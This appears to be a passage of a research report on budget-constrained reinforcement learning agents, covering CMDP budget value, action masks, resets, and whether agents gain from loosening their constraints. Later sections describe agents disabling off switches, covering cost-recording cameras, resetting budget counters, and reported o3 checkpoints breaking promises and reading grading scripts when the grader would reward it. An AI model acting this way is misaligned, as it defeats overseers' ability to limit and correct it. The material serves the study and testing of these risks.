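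Even where budget raises power, an agent may do better to spend it, since saving means giving up whatever the budget would buy now. To see how many goals favour saving, suppose an agent can afford one costly act. One is available now and $n$ others will be available later, with all their gains drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best act lies in the future for $n/(n+1)$ of goals, by the same count as for the seven outcomes. If the later acts become available only with probability $p$, all together or not at all, the agent saves for

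$$\frac{pn}{n+1}$$

of goals. With four later acts, this is 80% if they are certain and 40% if they have an even chance. So most goals favour saving only when many costly options lie ahead and the agent can count on reaching them.

### What an extra unit of budget is worth

An advertiser deciding how much to spend on each customer needs to know what every possible budget would achieve, whereas a CMDP is solved for one. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore compute the optimal value for all budgets at once. With $t$ steps to go, the agent chooses an action $a$ and assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to each possible next state:

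$$V_t(s,b)=\max_{a,\,b_{s'}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s',b_{s'})\Big]$$

subject to

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

The cap applies only to the average of the assigned budgets, so the agent can assign one next state more than it has left if it assigns others less. In the 3-or-10 example, it assigns 1 to the state where the 10 is available and 0 to the state where it isn't. With $p=0.5$, this uses only half a unit of budget. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divides its violation budget among next states in a similar way. Its agent therefore has a reason to move the allowance to wherever a risk brings the most reward. An allowance of 0.1 can become permission to fail with certainty in a state that the agent reaches with probability 0.1.

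Boutilier and Lu prove that value never falls as the budget rises. If the policy has to be deterministic and the run has a fixed number of steps, value rises in jumps at a finite number of "useful" budgets. Budget beyond one useful level adds no value until it reaches the next. In the seven-outcome example, the useful levels are 0 and 1 if the goal's best outcome is behind the door, and only 0 if it isn't.

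If policies can randomise, value is a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit is worth at most as much as the one before. In the 3-or-10 example with $p=0.5$, a unit of expected cost is worth 10 until the budget reaches 0.5, then 3 until it reaches 1.5, and nothing beyond that. An agent under an expected-cost cap therefore has most to gain from extra budget when its budget is small, and nothing to gain once the budget covers everything its goal could use.

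Under a per-run cap, budget doesn't always have diminishing returns. If the only worthwhile action gains 10 and uses 2 units of budget, the first unit is worth nothing and the second is worth 10. The agent can't smooth out this jump by randomising, because every run has to stay within the cap. So an agent just short of the budget it needs for a useful action can have a stronger reason to gain more than an agent with none.

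Boutilier and Lu simulated 1,000 advertising customers under a cap on expected cost and found diminishing returns. When the total budget rose from 1,000 to 2,000, each extra unit added about 2.7 in value. When it rose from 5,000 to 10,000, each extra unit added about 0.5. Spending varied widely between customers. In one run, 32.7% of customers cost more than the average allotment of 10.

They also tried to rein in this overspending by treating whatever was left of each customer's allotment as that customer's whole budget from then on. At the total budget of 10,000, the value fell from 18,110 to 6,329. The 3-or-10 example shows how such a policy can go wrong. The agent takes the 3 half the time, as planned under the expected-cost cap, but can then take the 10 only if it didn't take the 3. Its average reward is

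$$0.5\times3+0.5\times5=4,$$

which is less than the 5 it would get by always saving. A plan that relies on exceeding the budget in some runs works badly when the agent has to live within what is left.

Pooling the leftovers worked better. At every step, the program redivided the remaining total among all customers, so budget could move from someone who had lost interest to someone about to buy. Spending never exceeded the cap in 100 trials, and value was about the same as or higher than under the original plan. In a larger model built from real advertising data, pooling again prevented overspending but lowered value by 10% to 12%. Because spending less on one customer leaves more for the others, repeatedly recalculating the plan from what is left turns unspent budget into a resource, even if the original cap was only on the average.

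### An empty budget is a mask

Castellano and colleagues study the strictest version of a budget, in which each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total may never exceed a limit Δ. In their simplest example, going left earns a reward and causes damage, and going right ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. The agent is in the same place every time it chooses, so a policy can't do this based on position alone and must also track the remaining budget.

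This agent uses its whole budget because the budget has no better use later in the run. If the cap of 5 applied to expected cost instead, the best policy that ignores past damage would go left with probability 5/6 each time. It would cause more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs.

For each state and action, Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that still allows the agent to finish safely:

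$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the step can cause damage and 0 otherwise, and the maximum covers every next state that could occur. They prove that a policy meets the cap if and only if it never takes an action whose $k^*$ exceeds the remaining budget. The budget therefore acts as a mask, which removes more actions as the budget runs down. When no budget is left, the mask removes every action that might cause damage or make it unavoidable later, and the earlier results about masked agents apply.

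The formula also identifies savings unrelated to the agent's goal. Suppose a narrow doorway scrapes the robot once in each direction, and the robot can't stay overnight in the ward behind it. The robot needs a budget of 2 to go in and must keep 1 to get out. Every permitted policy keeps that reserve, whatever the robot's goal. An observer could mistake this for hoarding, so a tester should subtract the required reserve before asking why an agent leaves budget unspent.

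*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) applies the idea to ordinary learning algorithms. It adds the remaining budget, as a fraction of the original, to what the agent observes. If the budget goes below zero, the agent gets a penalty instead of its task reward at every step from then on. With an infinite penalty, as the theory assumes, the optimal policy never overspends, provided that some policy can stay within the budget, but in practice the penalty is a large finite number. The method requires non-negative costs because a negative cost could bring an overspent budget back above zero.

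Once the agent overspends, it gets the same finite penalty at every step, whatever it does. Unless it can end the run early, it has no reason to avoid further damage. A penalty that grows with the overspend would prevent this, as would a mask that stops the agent before it exceeds the limit.

One experiment by Sootla and colleagues shows why unspent budget isn't always evidence of saving. They trained agents to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40, then repeated the training without showing the agents their remaining budget. The agents that couldn't see it incurred much less cost and did much worse at the task. The researchers suggest that these agents were hedging. An agent that can't see its remaining budget may stay far below the limit because it can't tell when spending is safe. In a different pendulum task, where every run began in nearly the same position, hiding the budget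 made little difference, presumably because the agent could infer roughly how much it had spent from the state of the pendulum.

### When the limit depends on what might have happened

Under an expected-cost cap, an agent's remaining budget can differ greatly from its original budget minus what it has spent. In Haviv's example, the agent had to refuse a good option because of a branch it had already avoided. Chong and colleagues calculate that its limit at that point had fallen from 12.5% to 5%, even though it hadn't visited a bad state in either chain. The two branches were equally likely, and the avoided one exceeded the cap by 7.5 percentage points, so the other had to stay 7.5 points below it.

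They prove that under suitable conditions a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal later, if the constraint is adjusted in this way. If the agent reaches a branch with probability $q$ and spends a fraction $m$ of its time in bad states on average elsewhere, an original limit $d$ becomes

$$d+\frac{1-q}{q}\,(d-m).$$

In the earlier lottery example, "squander or save", $d$ is 30% and $m$ is 20%. A 0.2 chance of winning gives a limit of 70% after a win, and a 0.01 chance gives 1,020%, which is effectively no limit. This freedom comes from other runs, in which the agent lost the lottery and lived modestly, rather than from any care the winner took.

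Such a budget is hard to describe as something the agent holds, because the agent can't raise its limit in the middle of a run by spending less earlier. The plan settles the trade-off between branches in advance. But if the limit on bad states applies to every run, the winner is no longer allowed to squander the money. In a variant, Chong and colleagues let both winners and losers choose whether to buy a yacht. The per-run limit allows only winners to buy one, because a loser who bought one would be broke too often.

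A designer who wants this behaviour without a running tally can cap the expected cost of each branch separately. If the branch without choices has no cap, as Chong and colleagues recommend, the agent in Haviv's example can choose the high-reward option.

### Deadlines and resets

A budget that expires gives the agent a reason to use it up. Suppose the robot may make one costly trip in seven nights. Each evening it learns how much tonight's trip would gain, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let $W_m$ be the value of an unused trip with $m$ nights left. The robot travels tonight if the gain exceeds the value of keeping the trip for the remaining nights, so

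$$W_0=0,\qquad W_m=\frac{1+W_{m-1}^2}{2}.$$

| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain worth a trip | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 |

The robot is selective at first, but on the last night it takes any gain. In about 10% of weeks, it hasn't used its trip by then. A test covering only the first few nights would therefore make the robot look more restrained than it is.

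With an expected-cost cap of one trip a week, the threshold would be 6/7, or about 0.86, every night. The robot would not rush at the end of the week, but it would make two or more trips in 26% of weeks and none in 34%. The average gain would be 0.93 a week, compared with 0.82 under the per-run cap.

How often the allowance resets determines how long saving is useful. If it resets every week and leftovers expire, the robot has no reason to save a trip for the next week. Resetting it every night would also remove the reason to save within the week, but one trip a night permits seven times as many trips as one a week. Dividing the weekly allowance by seven would rule out trips entirely, as a mask does, because a seventh of a trip each night can never cover a whole one.

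If unused budget carries over without limit, the robot can save up a large amount and use it all at once. Ten weeks without a trip would allow ten trips in a single week. A cap on the saved budget prevents this, but a robot at the cap again has to use its next allowance or lose it. If several high-impact actions close together do more harm than the same number spread out, the designer also needs to limit how much budget the robot can use over a short period.

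Discounting can make an untouched budget grow. Sootla and colleagues update the remaining budget $z$ after a cost $c$ by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, a budget of 1 that the agent leaves alone becomes 2.7 after 100 steps. When task rewards have the same discount factor, this growth brings no advantage, since each later gain is worth correspondingly less. If costs are discounted more heavily than rewards, waiting can pay even when no better opportunity is coming. Sootla and colleagues avoided this growth in their experiments by setting the cost discount factor to 1.

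### Budgets that refill

If costs can be negative, the agent can earn budget as well as save it. Suppose the 3-or-10 example also has an action that restores 1 unit of budget but reduces task reward by 2. With a per-run cap and $p=0.5$, the agent can take the 3, refill, and keep the restored budget for the 10. This is worth $3-2+5=6$, compared with 5 for saving alone. The refill does nothing for the task itself and is useful only for what the budget allows, as money is useful for what it buys.

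A designer who offers credits for good behaviour should therefore check what the agent would do to earn them. For example, a robot that earns an allowance for every obstacle it clears from a corridor could earn more by putting obstacles there and then clearing them. To stop the robot from overspending first and repaying later, the designer needs one of the "anytime" limits that McMahan lists.

A method published in September 2026 shows how such a surplus can affect a learning agent. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider tasks that never end and costs that only have to balance out in the long run. Each step either adds to the agent's violations or offsets earlier ones, and a running total $z$ becomes part of the state. A positive $z$ means the agent is in debt, and a negative one means it has a surplus. If a step changes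 the total from $z$ to $z'$, the agent's reward becomes

$$r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z').$$

The function Φ is zero for any surplus. For a debt, it rises slowly at first and then linearly. Adding to a surplus therefore earns no bonus, but later violations incur no penalty until the surplus is gone. An agent with a surplus of 50 could commit the largest possible violation for 50 steps without penalty. The surplus is worth exactly the penalties it prevents, so it has value only if the agent can benefit from a violation.

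The algorithm doesn't plan to keep a surplus for long, though. It divides the task into episodes and plans each one as if any total left at the end were worthless, even though that total carries over to the next episode. Near the end of an episode, the agent therefore has a reason to use up its surplus for small gains, like the robot on its seventh night. With the settings in the paper's theorem, an episode lasts about 179 steps in a run of 32,000. The agent may still carry a surplus across episodes if its best actions happen to produce one.

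Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total violations grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee suits a cost such as power use, but not injuries.

### Testing for saving

Language-model agents now get explicit budgets for computation. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (October 2026) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 to work within such budgets. The agents either wrote code to complete tasks in simulated phone and office apps or moved through a small grid world. Each had a limit on steps, generated text or app calls, and saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

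The experiments measured how often agents solved a task within budget, how often they stopped before being cut off, and how much they spent. Before being trained with a penalty for overspending, the larger model solved only 37% of the app tasks within a budget of 36 steps. After this training, agents more often solved tasks within budget and stopped before being cut off, including at some budgets they hadn't seen in training.

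The reward determines whether leftover budget has any value in itself. The simplest budget reward gives 1 for a success within budget and 0 otherwise, regardless of how much is left. An agent trained this way may leave budget unspent, but its only reason to save is for later parts of the same task. Another kind of reward falls with each unit spent, starting with the first action, so the agent has a reason to spend less even when it has plenty left.

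Some trained agents economised more when budgets were tight. With 10 steps, they combined about 1.9 app calls into each step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever its budget. The agents that economised may have been responding to the stated total, and their instructions advised them to combine calls, so the difference doesn't show that they were saving steps for something.

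Unspent budget on one task can also make room for overspending on another. One of the rewards adjusts its penalty so that at most 5% of episodes exceed the budget. That limit covers all tasks together, so staying within budget on easy tasks leaves room to exceed it on hard ones. Lamb and colleagues apply the limit separately to each budget size to keep an agent from breaking tight budgets and compensating on generous ones.

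None of the experiments above tests directly for saving. A direct test would keep the present opportunity and the remaining budget fixed and change only the later opportunity. In the 3-or-10 example, the tester would offer the 3, vary the stated probability of the 10, and record how often the agent spends at each probability. Repeating this with many different task rewards would show whether saving is a general tendency.

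A useful control is to tell the agent that its budget will reset before the later opportunity. An agent that was saving its budget for the reward of 10 should then take the reward of 3 as well, because doing so no longer reduces what it can spend later. If it still declines the 3, it is probably avoiding the cost itself or hasn't understood the rule.

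## Whether the agent gains from loosening the constraint

An agent that saves budget is working within its limit. An agent might do even better if its limit changed, for instance if somebody removed the action mask or raised the budget cap. The size of that gain is easy to calculate. Whether the agent pursues it depends on how the agent learns and what its actions can affect.

### What loosening is worth

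An agent's gain from removing a constraint is the optimal value without it minus the optimal value with it. In the seven-outcome example, lifting the mask gives an average gain of 7/8 − 3/4 = 1/8. The gain is zero for three-sevenths of goals and averages about 0.22 for the rest. Opening just one of the four wards behind the door would give an average gain of 4/5 − 3/4 = 1/20.

At the margin, an extra unit of budget under an expected-cost cap is worth λ, which also averages 1/8 in the example. Removing a cap of 0.1 adds 0.9 units, so the agent gains 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 on average. This is slightly less than the gain from lifting the mask, because the capped agent already enters one night in ten.

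The table, calculated for this report, adds two fixed penalties and shows how many goals would make it worthwhile for the agent to give up some task reward to remove the constraint.

| Constraint | Average gain from removing it | Goals that gain more than 0.1 | Goals that gain more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on "forbidden" | 0.125 | 39.4% | 4.7% |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.1125 | 37.7% | 3.0% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.120 | 39.4% | 0% |
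| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.048 | 0% | 0% |

Here, an agent can gain at most λ by escaping a fixed penalty of λ, since it could always enter and take the penalty. The gain from lifting a mask, which forbids actions outright, has no such limit. If lifting the mask reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, the mask works exactly like a penalty of 0.1.

A designer can't remove this gain without choosing a constraint that has no effect, because the gain is zero only if the agent's best policy already satisfies the constraint. So the designer has to work on the other two conditions: whether any available action can change the constraint, and whether the agent's learning algorithm gives that action credit for what follows.

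### Learners that ignore an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the second condition. They add to an MDP a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$, and call the result a modified-action MDP. The function can represent, for example, a mask, a supervisor who interrupts the agent, or a damaged motor.

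An agent could respond to such overrides by steering towards states where they constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It could also adjust its policy to avoid triggering them, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector.

Three of the four algorithms they test keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated long-run rewards. After each step, the program moves the entry for the executed action towards

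$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The algorithms differ in which next action $a'$ they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest entry, whether or not an override would block it.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's policy, before any override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed next.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, has no such table. It tests variations of the whole policy and moves towards those that earn more total reward.

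Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal if there were no overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action, so it gives the agent an incentive to avoid future overrides but not to disguise its current choice. Empirical Sarsa has no stable solution in some environments. The evolution strategy maximises total reward, which accounts for both current and future overrides.

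Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, a supervisor stops it on the way half the time, and pressing a button that disables the supervisor's switch reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that accounts for the interruptions expects 0.5 without pressing the button and 0.9 with pressing it, so it presses the button. Q-learning values the route as if the agent were never interrupted, which gives 1 without pressing and 0.9 with pressing, so a Q-learning agent leaves the button alone. But nothing makes it avoid the button itself, and it would press the button if it lay on the shortest route.

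### Off switches and whisky

The experiments used two small gridworlds adapted from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, the agent may be stopped on its way to the goal for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by first pressing a button. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it gives the agent a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones, most of which lead away from the goal.

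| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The paper's plots cover 15 training runs per algorithm in each environment, though an appendix gives the number as 10. In Off-Switch, individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

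No algorithm did what a designer would want in both environments. Those that left the off switch alone also ignored the damage they did to themselves, because the switch and the damage both make the executed action differ from the chosen one, and the algorithms don't distinguish between the two causes.

A designer can separate the two cases by changing what the program records. If it records the action the agent chose and what happened next, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment and takes account of it. Recording the chosen action after whisky and the executed action after an interruption should therefore give the wanted behaviour in both gridworlds. This works only if the override depends on the agent's choice in the current state and not on the rest of its policy. The designer must also know in advance which overrides the agent should take into account.

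### When a mask is really invisible

The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly, but an agent under a permanent mask never executes the forbidden actions.

Suppose a switch elsewhere in the hospital lifts the mask on the storeroom door. The best ward behind the door is worth 0.9, and the best outcome elsewhere is worth 0.6. All Q-table entries start at 0. While the switch is off, the robot never gets through the door, so the entry for going through it stays at 0 and the robot expects 0.6 at most. With the switch on, the robot gets through and learns that the door is worth 0.9. Q-learning therefore assigns the switch a gain of 0.3, and the robot learns to use it.

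If the entries start at 1 instead, the blocked door always keeps that value. The robot then has no reason to touch the switch, but it keeps choosing a door that never opens. So whether the mask is invisible depends on an arbitrary starting value, unless the robot can sometimes carry out the forbidden action. In Off-Switch it can, because the supervisor interrupts only half the time. A designer could get the same effect by occasionally lifting the mask in a simulator, but the robot would then learn exactly what lies behind the door.

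A mask that removes actions before the agent chooses also affects the values that Q-learning learns, if the program takes the highest Q-value only from the permitted actions. The agent then solves an ordinary Markov decision process in which some states offer more actions than others, and a switch that leads to the states with more actions is worth using.

Many safety filters for robots are designed to be visible to the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They compare treating the filter as part of the environment during training with building it into the policy, and prove that the optimal values are the same under mild assumptions. Both versions optimise the reward the agent gets with the filter in place, so I expect training in both to reflect any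 reward the agent loses because of the filter.

Filters that replace unsafe actions with safe ones can make learning harder, because they turn many different unsafe actions into the same safe one and the agent can't tell which of them was closer to acceptable. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This gives an agent that still triggers corrections a further reason to prefer states without the filter. Once the agent has learned to choose safe actions, it incurs no penalty, and its gain from losing the filter is the same as it would be without the penalty.

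Ignoring overrides also has drawbacks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-analyses the modified-action MDP and notes that ignoring how the override works is generally suboptimal. In the button calculation, the agent that ignores the override earns 0.5 instead of 0.9, so a team that picks its algorithm by reward alone will tend to pick one that presses the button. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) describes another drawback, which applies to policy-gradient methods. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that did well, but they learn only from steps without an intervention, so the policy can stay unreliable in states where interventions are frequent.

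### A tracked budget has to be visible

Hiding the constraint is not an option if the agent is supposed to plan with it, as it has to under a per-run cap.

In the earlier choice between a reward of 3 now and an even chance of 10 later, each at a cost of 1, the agent earns 5 on average with a budget of 1 and 8 with a budget of 2. If some action reset the counter after the agent had taken the 3, that action would be worth up to 5 in task reward. Resetting the counter is an ordinary change of state, not an override, so all four of Langlois and Everitt's algorithms would credit the action with that reward, including Q-learning, which leaves the off switch alone in their gridworld.

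An expected-cost cap needs no counter during a run, so the agent has no counter to tamper with, but it could still tamper with how cost is measured. When the agent trains on task reward minus λ times recorded cost, each unit of cost that goes unrecorded spares it a penalty of λ. Lower recorded costs also reduce λ later, but the usual policy update treats λ as fixed and so doesn't reward the agent for this reduction.

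Whether an agent gains from loosening the constraint depends partly on whether its objective counts actual costs or recorded ones. Suppose a robot plans with a model that assigns a cost of 1 to being in the storeroom. Covering the camera that records its visits gains it nothing, because the model still assigns each visit a cost of 1. A robot trained on the camera's records earns more reward when the camera misses a visit, and training will reinforce whatever the robot did beforehand, such as covering the camera.

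The table lists what a budgeted agent could have reason to influence. It follows from the definitions and doesn't report observed behaviour.

| Quantity | What the agent could gain | Protection | What the protection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Permission to incur more cost | Only the owner can change it, on grounds the agent can't affect | A cap that is too tight takes longer to correct |
| Counter | Budget it has already spent | A separate system keeps the count, and the agent can only read it | Another system to maintain, whose reading may lag |
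| Cost measurement | Costs that use no budget and bring no penalty | Independent sensors and spot checks | Equipment and staff time |
| Reset date | A new allowance sooner | An outside clock sets it | No flexibility in a real emergency |

All four protections keep the quantity outside the environment that the agent can act on. Leaving it out of the agent's model or training environment is weaker. An agent that never encounters a way to change the counter in training can't learn to use one there, but its training also doesn't determine what it will do if the real building has one. The whisky problem also returns, because a robot whose model omits the cost sensor has no reason to avoid knocking it off the wall.

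An agent also gains nothing from getting its cap loosened if the new cap takes effect only after the period over which the agent adds up its reward. The owner of a robot that maximises each day's reward separately could therefore review its budget overnight. But such a robot would also ignore useful effects that last beyond the day, and the protection fails if the training program carries credit from one day to the next.

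### From gridworlds to language models

The gridworld results apply only partly to language models. Developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods, and Langlois and Everitt tested only one, REINFORCE, in one extra experiment. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst one and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact explanation of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, so it isn't safe to assume that a language model will ignore overrides in the way Q-learning does.

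Even if the update rule gave a language model no credit for avoiding an override, the model might learn from its instructions or training text that the override exists. How it uses that information depends on what training has taught it to pursue.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They test how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's swap these preferences. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what their documents say the grader rewards.

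One test resembles an action mask written in words. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the tool still works and the task can't be finished without it. The models tested were an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
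|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late checkpoint kept the promise depended largely on which choice it predicted would score well. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to that of users, company leaders and the law also grew on average during training, while the relative influence of those three changed comparatively little.

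Højmark and colleagues point out that their result comes from one training run of one model family, tested mostly on short programming tasks. In a first attempt to repeat it elsewhere, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The effect could depend on the training run, or the set-up could be at fault, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

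Neither experiment gave a model the chance to loosen a constraint, but both are relevant because a reward-seeking model respects a limit only as far as it expects the grader to enforce it. The cost measurement is therefore the weakest point in the table of targets. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grading script in up to a third of samples on some evaluations, which falls well short of altering it.

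Training could also make an agent more likely to loosen its limits without ever rewarding this directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Traits that tended to occur with that quality became more common during training, and traits that tended to occur without it became rarer. If an agent finishes more tasks in the runs where it gets round a limit, the same process would favour getting round limits.

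An experimenter could test for this by offering an agent a way to lift its constraint at a small, stated cost, and varying the task reward. In the seven-outcome example with a mask and a cost of 0.1, an agent that weighs the offer correctly accepts it for 39.4% of goals, all of which have their best outcome behind the door. An agent that never accepts may not detect the constraint, or may be unwilling to change it. An agent that also accepts when its best outcome is already permitted has probably learned to loosen constraints in general, and calculating how much reward the constraint takes from it will understate the problem.
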